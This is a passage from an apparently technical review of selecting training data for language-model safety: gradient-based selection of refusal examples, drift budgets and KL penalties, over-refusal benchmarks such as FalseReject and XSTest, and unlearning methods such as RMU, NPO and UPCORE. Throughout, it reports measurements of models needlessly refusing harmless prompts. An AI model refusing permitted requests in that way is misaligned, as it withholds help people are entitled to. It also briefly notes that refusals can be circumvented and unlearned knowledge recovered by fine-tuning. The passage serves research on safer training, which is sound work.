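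Some directions separate harmful from harmless requests better than others. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient descent produced more refusals of harmful prompts, at any given level of over-refusal, than the one found by subtracting averages. *Minionese* (2026) describes research that found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing. If a model recognizes a harmful request but answers anyway, a few example refusals may be enough to restore the link between recognizing harm and refusing. If it doesn't recognize the harm, it needs examples that teach it to.

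For example, suppose the first coordinate of a gradient represents refusing more often, and the second represents telling burglars from locksmiths. A refusal to a burglar has gradient (1, 0.2), and a helpful answer to a locksmith has gradient (−1, 0.2). If the target set contains only refusals like this one, the helpful answer has a dot product of −0.96 with it and ranks last. If the target set contains equal numbers of both, its average gradient is (0, 0.2). No number of copies of the refusal can come close to matching that average, but one example of each kind, equally weighted, matches it exactly.

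When a developer selects examples by gradients, the target set should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Otherwise the method will treat examples that teach the model to tell the two apart as working against the goal.

There is still no direct evidence on whether gradients help choose examples for teaching a model new distinctions. Pharmacist started from a model without safety training, but it selected thousands of examples and didn't measure over-refusal. Results from other methods suggest that coverage matters more for teaching new distinctions than for repair. For example, Bianchi and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 examples to make a model that rarely refused substantially safer, and the phrasing of the examples mattered.

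### Outdated, skewed and unavailable gradients

A gradient is computed at one point in training, but the model keeps changing. LESS therefore averages over four saved copies of the model, and with only one copy its average score fell from 49.3 to 47.8. *ClusterUCB* (2025) describes methods that recompute the scores after each stage of training. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) selects examples again at every step by comparing each candidate's gradient with the average of the others in its batch. Recomputing matters less for a brief repair than for a long training run because the model changes less.

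Using cosine similarity corrects the bias toward short responses, but it also discards the gradient's magnitude. The analysis of BADGE showed that the last-layer gradient for a safe response is larger when the model is more likely to fail. Without this information, a prompt that the model refuses 99% of the time can score as highly as one that it almost never refuses. Developers can avoid this by measuring failure rates first and applying gradient selection only to prompts on which the model sometimes fails.

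Averaging gradients over tokens can also obscure the decision to refuse. If a 100-token response refuses in its first five tokens, those are only 5% of the tokens averaged. The rest concern explanation and style, so two long refusals can have similar gradients mainly because the same model wrote both. Using short standard refusals, or computing gradients from only the opening tokens, would make the comparison more relevant to safety.

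Choosing examples by their similarity to a target also ignores damage to the model's other abilities. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) argues that LESS can select examples that conflict with a model's general abilities, and that even an example with a moderate gradient can do harm if the gradient points in a direction that conflicts with those abilities. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) addresses this by limiting the predicted change on reference data.

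Computation is less of an obstacle for small safety pools than for general instruction data. Computing the LESS gradients for about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, the 2,483 examples in Pham and colleagues' pool would take less than half an hour, plus the time for preliminary training.

Developers who fine-tune a closed model through an interface can't compute its gradients. They can choose examples with an open model instead, because examples chosen with one model often work for another. Xia, Malladi and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to choose data for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, and both models did better than with randomly selected data. Nayak and colleagues found that even a model with 135 million parameters could choose useful examples for larger ones. But these were tests of general skills, and the open model may refuse requests that the closed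 model answers. Developers can also sample the closed model's responses to find its failures, which is slower but doesn't require the two models to have the same weaknesses.

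## Limiting capability loss and over-refusal

Training a model to refuse harmful requests also changes how it responds to other requests. One reason is that training on refusals adjusts parameters that also affect other behavior, so an update that makes refusals more likely can make correct mathematical reasoning less likely. Another is lexical overfitting, in which the model learns from refusal examples to react to particular words.

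The choice of examples affects both problems, though changes to the training itself sometimes work better.

### Reasoning loss depends on the data

Huang and colleagues found that training on 1,000 short refusals halved one reasoning model's accuracy and did similar damage to two other 32-billion-parameter models, which each lost about 15 points on GPQA. Training on SafeChain examples, which contain long reasoning, lowered the score of one of these two models by 8 points and the other by only 1, but it also did little to improve safety. The model that lost 1 point had learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and a related model had written the SafeChain examples. Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself.

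Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each. They then asked the original model to rewrite the reasoning and answers in its own words, and repeated the training with the rewritten data. If a rewrite was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original text.

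| Safety data | Reasoning accuracy, original wording | Reasoning accuracy, model's own words | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal (short, fixed reasoning) | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT (a structured assessment of harm) | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before safety training, the model's reasoning accuracy was 57.8% and its rate of safe responses was 38.3%. All three datasets made it about equally safe, but STAR-1 preserved about twice as much reasoning accuracy as the other two. A developer who tested only safety would miss this difference. Rewriting recovered much of the accuracy lost with the other two datasets.

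Some of the measured loss may come from responses that never reached a usable answer. The tests cut off responses at 5,000 tokens, and the model trained on R1-ACT scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would score about 10%. This could also help explain why the STAR-1 paper reported a loss of only about 1 point on a different model.

The number of examples mattered too. When Xie and colleagues trained models on 100, 300 and 600 DirectRefusal examples, the models' answers to mathematics problems became less similar to the original model's as the number rose, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Yet ten examples from any of the three datasets raised the rate of safe responses to between 88% and 98%. For a model like this one, stopping at a small number of examples may protect reasoning better than any selection method.

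*SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects moderately difficult examples for reinforcement learning. This training rewards responses that pass automatic checks.

### A budget for drift

If reasoning suffers because the model drifts from its original behavior, a developer could look for examples that cause little drift. *SAFE-DRIFT* derives a selection rule from this idea. The method needs a candidate pool, a target set that shows the behavior to improve, and a reference set of prompts on which the model's behavior should not change.

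Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change that training makes to the parameters. The derivation has four steps:

1. **Measure the drift.** Drift is the average divergence between the original model's responses and the new model's on the reference prompts. It is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so its slope at $\Delta\theta = 0$ is zero. For small changes, it is therefore about $\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for the original model's own responses to those prompts.
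2. **Measure the progress.** If $g$ is the average gradient of the target examples, the target loss falls by about $-g^\top \Delta\theta$.
3. **Set the limits.** The best update makes the most progress without exceeding a drift budget $B$ or a maximum length $r$:
$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ -g^\top\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\Delta\theta \le B,\quad \|\Delta\theta\| \le r.$$
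4. **Solve for the update.** When both limits matter, the solution satisfies $g + \sigma F\Delta\theta + 2\mu\Delta\theta = 0$, where the multipliers $\sigma$ and $\mu$ show how much extra progress a looser drift or length limit would allow. Setting $\alpha = 2\mu/\sigma$ and rearranging gives
$$\Delta\theta^* \propto -(F+\alpha I)^{-1} g .$$

In optimal design, $F$ measured information about the parameters. Here, a large value of $F$ in some direction means that moving that way changes the model's responses a lot, so the best update moves less in that direction. If the drift budget is large, $\alpha$ becomes very large and the best update follows $-g$, much as LESS does.

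Suppose the model can change in only two directions, and a step in one causes 25 times as much drift as an equal step in the other. Steps can be at most 0.1 long, and the drift budget is 0.01. The table compares an ordinary gradient step with the best step within the budget for three targets. Each target's coordinates give its direction of fastest improvement, with the higher-drift direction first.

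| Target | Drift, ordinary step | Progress, ordinary step | Drift, limited step | Progress, limited step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in both directions: (1, 1) | 0.065 | 0.141 | 0.010 | 0.118 |
| Mostly expensive: (1.37, 0.37) | 0.117 | 0.141 | 0.010 | 0.064 |
| Only cheap: (0, 1.41) | 0.005 | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.141 |

For the target (1, 1), $\alpha$ is about 5.3 and the best step is (0.020, 0.098). This step causes 85% less drift than the ordinary step and makes 16% less progress. The drift limit reduces progress by more than half when the target lies mostly in the high-drift direction, and has no effect when the target lies entirely in the low-drift direction.

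By a standard inequality, if the drift is $D$, the probability of any chosen kind of response can rise by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, averaged over the reference prompts. For a drift of 0.01, the average increase is about 7 percentage points at most. If the reference prompts were harmless requests, this would limit the increase in over-refusal.

### From the best update to a set of examples

The developer can't apply $\Delta\theta^*$ directly through a fine-tuning dataset, so the method looks for $k$ examples whose average gradient step $\Delta\theta(S)$ comes close to it:

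$$\min_{|S|=k}\ \big(\Delta\theta(S)-\Delta\theta^*\big)^\top (F+\alpha I)\,\big(\Delta\theta(S)-\Delta\theta^*\big).$$

This measure of distance gives more weight to errors in directions that cause a lot of drift. If the target is (1, 1), a candidate that would move the model by (0.07, 0.07) has a higher cosine similarity than one that would move it by (0, 0.1), because the first points exactly at the target. But the first candidate's distance from the best step is 0.08 and the second's is 0.013, so *SAFE-DRIFT* ranks the second higher.

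The method builds the set greedily, adding the candidate that brings the combined update closest to $\Delta\theta^*$. Like matching pursuit, it therefore tends to avoid near-copies.

A full Fisher matrix for a language model would be far too large, so the researchers kept the 64 to 512 directions that mattered most for the reference prompts. They added 16 to 128 more directions that captured much of what remained in the target and candidate gradients.

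Fine-tuning can exceed the drift budget because the greedy set only approximates the best update, and because the derivation covers one small step while fine-tuning takes many.

### Results on ordinary tasks

The researchers tested the method on OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter open model, in four settings, selecting 5% to 25% of each pool. They compared it with random selection, LESS, DSIR and Prismatic. DSIR picks text with words and short phrases like the target's. Prismatic groups candidates by gradient and favors small groups.

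The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points, averaged over three runs. In each setting, the target test is listed first, and the other tests measure behavior that training should not change.

| Setting and test | Random | DSIR | LESS | Prismatic | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: HumanEval | +13.6 | +12.2 | +11.6 | +11.8 | +13.2 |
| Coding: StereoSet (stereotyping) | +0.5 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
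| Medicine: MedQA | +3.3 | +3.9 | +2.1 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| Medicine: TruthfulQA | −6.9 | −8.3 | −6.2 | −8.0 | −3.8 |
| Medicine: BBQ (social bias) | −2.6 | −0.4 | +1.4 | −7.1 | +0.7 |
| Emotional support: ESConv | +4.7 | +3.9 | +5.3 | +3.7 | +3.9 |
| Emotional support: GSM8K (mathematics) | +6.4 | +6.5 | +7.2 | +6.9 | +8.4 |
| Instructions: IFEval | +3.5 | −0.4 | +2.2 | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| Instructions: MMLU | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

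*SAFE-DRIFT* did well in the coding and instruction settings, but its leads over random selection there were smaller than the variation between runs.

The medical setting shows the clearest trade-off. Compared with random selection, *SAFE-DRIFT* reduced the loss on TruthfulQA from 6.9 points to 3.8, but it also reduced the gain on MedQA from 3.3 points to 1.5. A developer might get the same result by training less on randomly selected examples. If both scores changed linearly during training, a model halfway through that training would gain about 1.7 points on MedQA and lose about 3.5 on TruthfulQA, slightly better than *SAFE-DRIFT* on both.

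A repeat of the medical test, with BBQ and TruthfulQA as the reference set, had different results. *SAFE-DRIFT* gained 9.0 points on MedQA, more than any other method. But its score on TruthfulQA, which the method was supposed to protect, fell by 10.5 points, almost as much as the 10.7 under random selection.

*SAFE-DRIFT* also did worse than some alternatives on directly measured drift when the researchers repeated the coding test on five models from two families. It had the lowest predicted drift on all five but the lowest actual drift on only two, in one case tied with Prismatic. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, its predicted drift was about a twelfth of that under random selection, yet its actual drift was higher (0.0127 compared with 0.0106) and its coding gain was slightly smaller. Its best result was on the smallest model, where it gained 28.3 points on HumanEval, compared with 16.5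 for the best alternative.

### Measuring entanglement

To find out whether a drift budget would substantially limit improvement in the target behavior, the researchers measured entanglement, the extent to which the target and reference behaviors depend on the same parameters. They split the directions that the method tracks into two groups, those that affect the reference responses most and the rest. An example counts as entangled if its gradient agrees with the target's in both groups, and as clean if it agrees only in the second.

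Entangled examples made up 77% of the pool in the medical setting, 31% in coding, 26% in instruction following and 8% in emotional support. *SAFE-DRIFT* gave up the most progress in the medical setting. In the emotional support setting, mathematics scores improved under every method, so there was no loss to prevent. These results fit the two-direction example, but four settings are too few to establish a pattern. The measure also counts only whether gradients agree, not how strongly, so a small share of entangled examples could still do a lot of damage.

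*SAFE-DRIFT* did not include refusal among its targets, so applying its method to refusal examples is an extrapolation, though the mathematics applies to any target. The target set would contain known failures paired with refusals, and the reference set would contain ordinary requests, reasoning problems and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Entanglement would probably be high. Experiments on refusal directions suggest that much of what refusal examples teach is to refuse more often, which also changes responses to the harmless look-alikes and so would cause a lot of drift. Limiting drift also preserves the original model's mistakes, including any refusals of harmless requests.

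### Replay and KL penalties

Replay is a simpler way to protect a behavior, in which the developer mixes examples of that behavior into the training data. In the coding setting, the researchers added StereoSet examples to the data chosen by DSIR, LESS and Prismatic, at 10% or 20% of the training set. The results were poor. With 10% replay, LESS gained only 2.2 points on HumanEval instead of 11.6. Drift increased from 0.0098 without replay to 0.0152 with 10% and 0.0181 with 20%.

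The likely reason is that the StereoSet examples were fixed sentences, half stereotyped and half not, and training on them shifted the model toward those sentences instead of preserving its original behavior. A developer who replays ordinary requests should consider using the original model's own responses, provided they are good. The experiment provides little evidence about that kind of replay.

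A KL penalty avoids this problem by penalizing drift directly. At each training step, it measures how much the new model's token probabilities on reference text differ from the original model's and adds a multiple of that difference to the loss. It needs no labels, but the developer has to run both models on the reference text throughout training.

In the medical setting, the penalty worked better than choosing examples for low drift:

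| Method | Change on MedQA | Change on reference tests | Actual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIR | +3.6 | −8.1 | 4.2 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +3.4 | −3.5 | 4.0 |
| LESS with KL penalty | +2.1 | +0.7 | 2.0 |
| Prismatic with KL penalty | +3.0 | +0.9 | 1.5 |

Prismatic with the penalty gained almost as much on MedQA as *SAFE-DRIFT*, and its reference scores rose slightly instead of falling. The researchers didn't try the penalty with examples chosen by *SAFE-DRIFT*, but a developer could combine the two. In the emotional support setting, the penalty strength tuned on held-out data was zero, as expected when the target and reference behavior don't conflict.

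A developer who controls the training code should probably try a KL penalty before a drift-based selection method. Selection is more useful with a fine-tuning service that accepts a dataset but doesn't let the developer change the loss.

### Choosing task and reference data together

Replay and KL penalties both need reference examples, and some examples protect a model better than others. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DualSelect, which chooses reference examples according to what the training is about to damage. It addresses the reverse of this section's problem, since the developer wants to teach an ordinary task and the reference examples are harmful requests with safe responses.

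Let $\ell$ be an example's loss, $g_{\text{task}}$ the recent average gradient of the task data and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the average gradient of the chosen reference examples. DualSelect works as follows:

1. Before each pass through the data, score every reference example $j$ by $\ell_j - c\cos(g_j, g_{\text{task}})$, where $c$ is a fixed weight, and choose the top 10%. These are safe responses that the model finds unlikely and that the task training would make even less likely.
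2. In each batch, score every task example $i$ by $\ell_i - \mu\cos(g_i, g_{\text{ref}})$, where $\mu$ is another fixed weight. Keep the examples with the lowest scores until they contain 90% of the tokens to be learned.
3. Update the model with the gradient of those task examples plus a fraction of $g_{\text{ref}}$.

The last step makes this a form of selective replay. When Llama 3 8B was trained on a dataset that mixed instructions with potentially unsafe conversations, DualSelect reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 15.8%, while the over-refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 5.8%. Two competing filters, TOSS and SQSD, had over-refusal rates of 10.4% and 7.7%.

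Chen and colleagues kept the task examples fixed to isolate the effect of the choice of reference examples. They measured safety by how often an AI judge preferred a model's responses to those of a model with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Reference examples | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random, chosen once | 80.8% | 64.2% |
| Random, chosen again before each pass | 81.7% | 64.3% |
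| Highest loss, chosen once | 82.9% | 64.1% |
| DualSelect | 88.0% | 64.9% |

Random reference examples provided most of the gain over 50%, the level that would indicate no difference. Choosing examples for their conflict with the task added about 6 points, and the whole procedure took 34% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. Using the full reference pool gave worse results than using the chosen tenth.

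For refusal training, a developer could reverse the roles, using refusals as the task data and harmless requests with helpful answers as the reference pool. The scoring rule would then identify the harmless requests whose answers refusal training was most likely to make worse. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be a direct way to limit over-refusal.

### Spending part of the budget on harmless prompts

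Over-refusal doesn't go away when the safety set is small. Xie and colleagues tested their models on XSTest's harmless prompts, all of which the original model had answered. These are the shares that the models still answered after training:

| Safety data | 10 examples | About 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 30.2% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 43.8% | 81.2% |

Bianchi and colleagues found that more safety data led to more exaggerated caution, but in this study ten examples caused as much over-refusal as 1,000 or more. The models often repeated stock phrases from their training data, such as "I should not answer this question". The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, but the full R1-ACT dataset also trains the model to conclude that a request is not harmful, which probably explains why the full dataset caused the least over-refusal.

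The budget therefore has to cover harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones as well as refusals, as in the mixed arms of the Self-Mined Hardness experiment. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides 15,000 such prompts for training and 1,100 for testing, in 44 categories.

FalseReject used one language model to write prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and another to judge whether each was safe. It kept a prompt only if at least one of several other models refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. This applies selection by failure to over-refusal, and it makes a large difference when the budget is small. A fixed group of models refused 40% of FalseReject's prompts on average, compared with 12% of XSTest's and 6% of those in OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts. Most prompts drawn at random from OR-Bench would be ones that models already answer.

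The researchers then fine-tuned models that had no earlier safety training on 12,000 ordinary examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. The responses in FalseReject explain the safe reading of a request, answer that reading, and point out what would be unsafe. Tulu 3 is a general instruction dataset, and OpenThoughts contains examples with long reasoning. The results below are for Llama 3 8B.

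| Training data | OR-Bench prompts not flatly refused | FalseReject test prompts not flatly refused | Harmful prompts handled safely (Sorry-Bench) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 44.6% | 57.4% | 94.7% | 52.2% |
| Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 64.7% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 54.0% |
| OpenThoughts | 98.3% | 97.3% | 32.9% | 66.6% |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

With Tulu 3, over-refusal fell sharply on FalseReject's own test but much less on OR-Bench, so the model may have partly learned to recognize the style of FalseReject's prompts. With OpenThoughts, training on answers to harmless requests made the model far safer, presumably because those answers discuss what would be harmful. Capability hardly changed in either case.

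The scoring may make these results look better than they are. It counts a cautious partial answer as a success for both harmless and harmful prompts, so a model that gave such an answer to every request would score 100% on both even if it couldn't distinguish them.

### What share is enough?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested only one mixture, in which FalseReject made up about 10% of the training data. The ratio of harmless look-alikes to refusals would be more useful to a safety developer, but it can't be determined from their experiment. Models trained on Tulu 3 alone responded safely to at least 99% of the harmful prompts in one test, so Tulu 3 evidently contained refusals of its own. In the Self-Mined Hardness experiment, look-alikes made up half of the mixed training sets, and the models still refused 30% to 66% of new look-alikes. A 10% share can therefore be enough in a general dataset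 even though a 50% share can be too small in a pure safety set. None of the published experiments covered here varies the share while holding the rest of the training fixed.

The safety lost by replacing a given share of refusals with harmless examples depends on the budget. In Pham and colleagues' results for stratified refusals, replacing 50 of 150 refusals would raise the mean harm score from about 1.19 to 1.59, if the harmless examples had no effect of their own. Replacing 150 of 500 would raise it only from 0.61 to 0.72. The real increase could be larger, because harmless examples that resemble harmful ones can also make a model less cautious about harmful prompts.

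A developer could start with equal numbers of examples that refuse harmful requests and examples that answer harmless requests resembling them. They could then train a few versions of the model with different proportions of the two and keep the safest one that stays under the limit on over-refusal. Each training run takes little compute with only ten to a few hundred examples.

Harmless examples need to be chosen as carefully as refusals. Harmless requests that the current model refuses are better choices than those it already answers, and sampling several responses to each candidate identifies them. Repeating this check after a first round of refusal training helps, because that training creates new needless refusals. Pairing each refusal with a harmless request that uses the same vocabulary should also help.

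However, someone should read the selected prompts, because harmful requests mislabeled as harmless also rank at the top of this list. Training on helpful answers to them would teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

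## Choosing what to unlearn and what to retain

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a user who gets around the refusals can still reach it. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. The developer trains on a forget set $D_f$ and a retain set $D_r$ together, by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y \mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y \mid x;\theta)\big].$$

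The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model forgets the unwanted material, the retain loss $\ell_r$ rises if it forgets anything else, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The simplest forget loss, gradient ascent, makes the responses in the forget set less and less likely. It keeps pushing at full strength after the model has forgotten them, which can ruin the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses a loss whose push fades:

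$$\ell_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. At the start, NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push is down to about a quarter of that once the response's log-probability has fallen by 20.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead. Its forget loss is

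$$\ell_f = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \big\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\big\|^2,$$

where $h_\theta(t)$ is the activity at one layer for token $t$, $L$ is the number of tokens, $u$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ is a constant. This scrambles the activity on unwanted text, while the retain loss keeps the activity on other text close to the original. Afterwards, the model tends to produce nonsense when it gets text on the forgotten subject.

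With both methods, forgetting spreads beyond the examples in the forget set. This lets a developer train on a sample of the unwanted material instead of all of it, but it also damages related knowledge that the model should keep. A selection method therefore has to control how far the forgetting spreads as well as what it covers.

### How small a forget set can be

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested how much of a forget set is necessary. One test used WMDP-Bio, a benchmark for unlearning hazardous biology, which has a forget set of 600 articles and a separate set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Unlearning effectiveness is 100% minus the model's accuracy on the questions, so guessing at random gives an effectiveness of about 75%.

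The table shows results for RMU on a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr. The ± figures are standard deviations over five random draws.

| Forget data | Unlearning effectiveness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 58.5% |
| All 600 articles | 69.5% | 57.5% |
| 5%, random | 72.0% ± 1.8 | 56.7% ± 0.4 |
| 5%, largest gradients | 72.6% | 56.8% |
| 5%, middling distance from a cluster center | 73.8% | 56.9% |
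| 5%, best memorized by the model | 69.5% | 57.3% |

Thirty articles worked as well as 600, and no selection rule clearly beat a random draw. NPO gave similar results, with 72.5% for a random 5% and 74.1% for the full set.

However, the smaller sets needed more training passes. One pass was enough for 600 articles, while 30 articles took 20 passes and six took 100. In each case the model processes the equivalent of 600 articles, so a small forget set reduces the work of collecting text but not the amount of computation.

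To explain the effect, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words in each small set that were most relevant to biosecurity. They then deleted the rest of the text and ran RMU for 300 passes on the remaining words. This produced most, but not all, of the unlearning. RMU apparently needs little more than a reliable signal of the subject, which technical terms provide.

The models unlearned with small sets were about as resistant to attack prompts as the others. An optimized attack prompt lowered unlearning effectiveness by 20.7 points after unlearning with 5% of the articles and by 21.8 points after unlearning with all of them. Small sets did worse in some tests of later fine-tuning, in which Pal and colleagues took models unlearned with NPO and trained them on up to 600 ordinary examples, either mathematics problems or news articles. The biology models fine-tuned on mathematics,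 for example, recovered the forgotten knowledge faster and more fully if they had been unlearned with small sets. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so a developer planning such a release shouldn't settle for the smallest set that passes the benchmark.

### Enough data, or an easy test?

These results could mean that a few dozen articles are enough, or that the benchmark is too easy. Pal and colleagues suspect that the forget sets are redundant because their examples are correlated, and that the effect might be much weaker with independent examples.

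Redundant content can't be the whole explanation. In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B unlearn short facts that don't imply one another, such as which country a university is in. They left a random 10% of the facts on a topic out of the forget set and unlearned the rest by gradient ascent. The model forgot the omitted facts too. Its word-overlap score on those questions fell from 1.0, a perfect match with the correct answers, to 0.02. However, the omitted facts did share a subject and a format with the unlearned ones.

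The benchmark is also poor at detecting whether unlearning has gone too far. A model that has forgotten all of biology would score about the same on the WMDP-Bio questions as one that has forgotten only the hazardous parts. The first model should show a larger drop in MMLU, but the difference may be small because most of MMLU's subjects are unrelated to biology.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, applied RMU to a Mistral model with the official biology forget set and reported the relevant MMLU subjects separately. The model's overall MMLU score fell by only 2.7 points, but its score fell by 12.5 points in college biology and 13.5 in college medicine.

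So a small random set can be enough to disable a model's knowledge of a subject, but 30 articles probably don't define the limits of what the model should forget. A developer who uses a small forget set should test the model on hazardous subtopics that the set leaves out and on related harmless subjects.

### Removing outliers from the forget set

UPCORE is a method for selecting what to unlearn that aims to limit damage to the model's other knowledge. Patil and colleagues found that this damage can be predicted from the variance of the model's hidden states, which measures how widely its internal representations of the questions in the forget set are spread. Across topics, the correlation between this variance and the model's general performance after unlearning was −0.71. The model's confidence in the facts and the similarity between the facts' gradients and those of MMLU questions each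 had almost no correlation with the damage.

The method therefore makes the forget set more compact:

1. Run the model on each question and record its hidden state at the last token, in the next-to-last layer.
2. Fit an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the examples at random values of randomly chosen features until each one is alone.
3. Remove the 10% of examples that are easiest to isolate.
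4. Unlearn the remaining 90% with any method.

Outliers are easy to isolate because few other examples are near them. If example $d$ takes $h(d)$ splits on average, its outlier score is

$$2^{-h(d)/c(n)},$$

where $c(n)$ is the typical number of splits for a set of $n$ examples. For 400 examples, $c(n)$ is about 11.1. An example that takes 11.1 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only five scores 0.73.

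Patil and colleagues divided the facts into seven topics, used one as the retain set and unlearned each of the others separately. They compared UPCORE with using the full forget set and with using a random 90% of it. The table shows average scores after ten passes of gradient ascent. The first two columns measure overlap with the correct answers, and general performance combines several measures on material the model should keep.

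| Forget set | Facts to forget | Neighboring facts | General performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.433 |
| Full set | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
| Random 90% | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.211 |
| UPCORE | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.350 |

UPCORE preserved much more general performance for the same amount of forgetting. But even with UPCORE, the score on neighboring facts fell by more than three-quarters, so choosing a better forget set did little to make this kind of unlearning precise.

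Results from a single checkpoint can mislead, because with every method the model forgets more and suffers more damage as training goes on. The UPCORE paper therefore also plots forgetting against performance on other data throughout training and measures the area under the curve. UPCORE had the largest area with all three unlearning methods tested. On neighboring facts, it scored 0.608 with gradient ascent, compared with 0.568 for the full set. The figures were 0.524 and 0.488 with training to give answers like "I don't know", and 0.319 and 0.237 with NPO. The gains were smaller on a second dataset of trivia questions. The averages cover only six topics and have no margins of error, but they all favor UPCORE.

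Removing more than 10% of the examples didn't help further. The trade-off got worse at 20% and changed little beyond 30%.

This approach is weakest on the omitted facts. Gradient ascent reduced the score on them to 0.05, but NPO reduced it only to 0.23. A company under court order to delete particular records would be reckless to leave some out and hope the forgetting spreads to them.

### When a forget set should be broad

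Other experiments suggest that more varied forget sets work better. Zhu and colleagues developed a way to generate one from just a subject's name. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, divides the subject into ten subdomains and lists 20 points in each for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students. It then writes five textbook chapters on each of the 800 points. The forget set consists of the 20,000 longest sentences in these chapters.

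The researchers compared this set with the official one, which experts had compiled, and with two cheaper alternatives. Their score is half the percentage drop in accuracy on the hazardous questions, minus half the average percentage drop on general benchmarks. The table shows averages over two models and three unlearning methods, including RMU.

| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
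| Compiled by experts | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| Synthetic textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Relevant text filtered from large public datasets | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Key facts generated from a keyword | 8.7 | 14.1 |

The textbook set nearly matched the expert set overall. The expert set's lower cybersecurity average comes from one combination of model and method that badly damaged general performance. The four sets differ in more than variety, but another experiment better isolated the effect of variety. When Zhu and colleagues removed steps from the process, the text became more repetitive and unlearning tended to get worse. The full process also worked better for unlearning the Harry Potter novels than either a one-step version or excerpts from the books.

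The two experiments measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict UPCORE. Zhu and colleagues measured variety by how many word sequences the texts shared, while UPCORE uses the spread of hidden states. A set of texts can vary in wording and still be close in meaning. UPCORE also had a different task, removing unusual items from a list of facts on one topic, while the textbook set had to represent a whole field of knowledge.

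*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes domain-level forgetting, which removes a whole subject, such as everything about Harry Potter, from instance-level forgetting, which removes particular statements, such as a character's age. A forget set for a whole subject should cover its subtopics, since nobody can list every fact. A forget set for particular statements should contain many paraphrases of each statement and little else. If the forget set is built from fixed question templates, the model can learn to suppress the template and may still answer the same question when it is worded differently.

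UPCORE's advice is most useful when a developer has assembled the forget set automatically, because many of the outliers may not belong in it. When experts have confirmed that every item is hazardous, an outlier may be the only example of a rare danger, and the developer should keep it. Someone has to read the outliers to tell mistakes from rare dangers, as with rare requests in refusal data.

A forget set can also be too narrow because the model can infer a forgotten fact from others. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it if it still knows that they have the same parents. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for chains of facts that support each target. They then find the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, and add the one in which the model has the lowest total confidence to the forget set. Suppose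 the model is 90% sure that Arthur is Ron's father and 60% sure that he is Ginny's, and 80% sure that Molly is Ron's mother and 70% sure that she is Ginny's. The method adds the two facts about Ginny, which have a total confidence of 1.3.

They tested this on 100 facts about Harry Potter characters. The table gives results for NPO with a retain loss. The first score for each model measures how thoroughly unlearning broke the supporting chains, and the second is the share of answers about neighboring facts that stayed the same.

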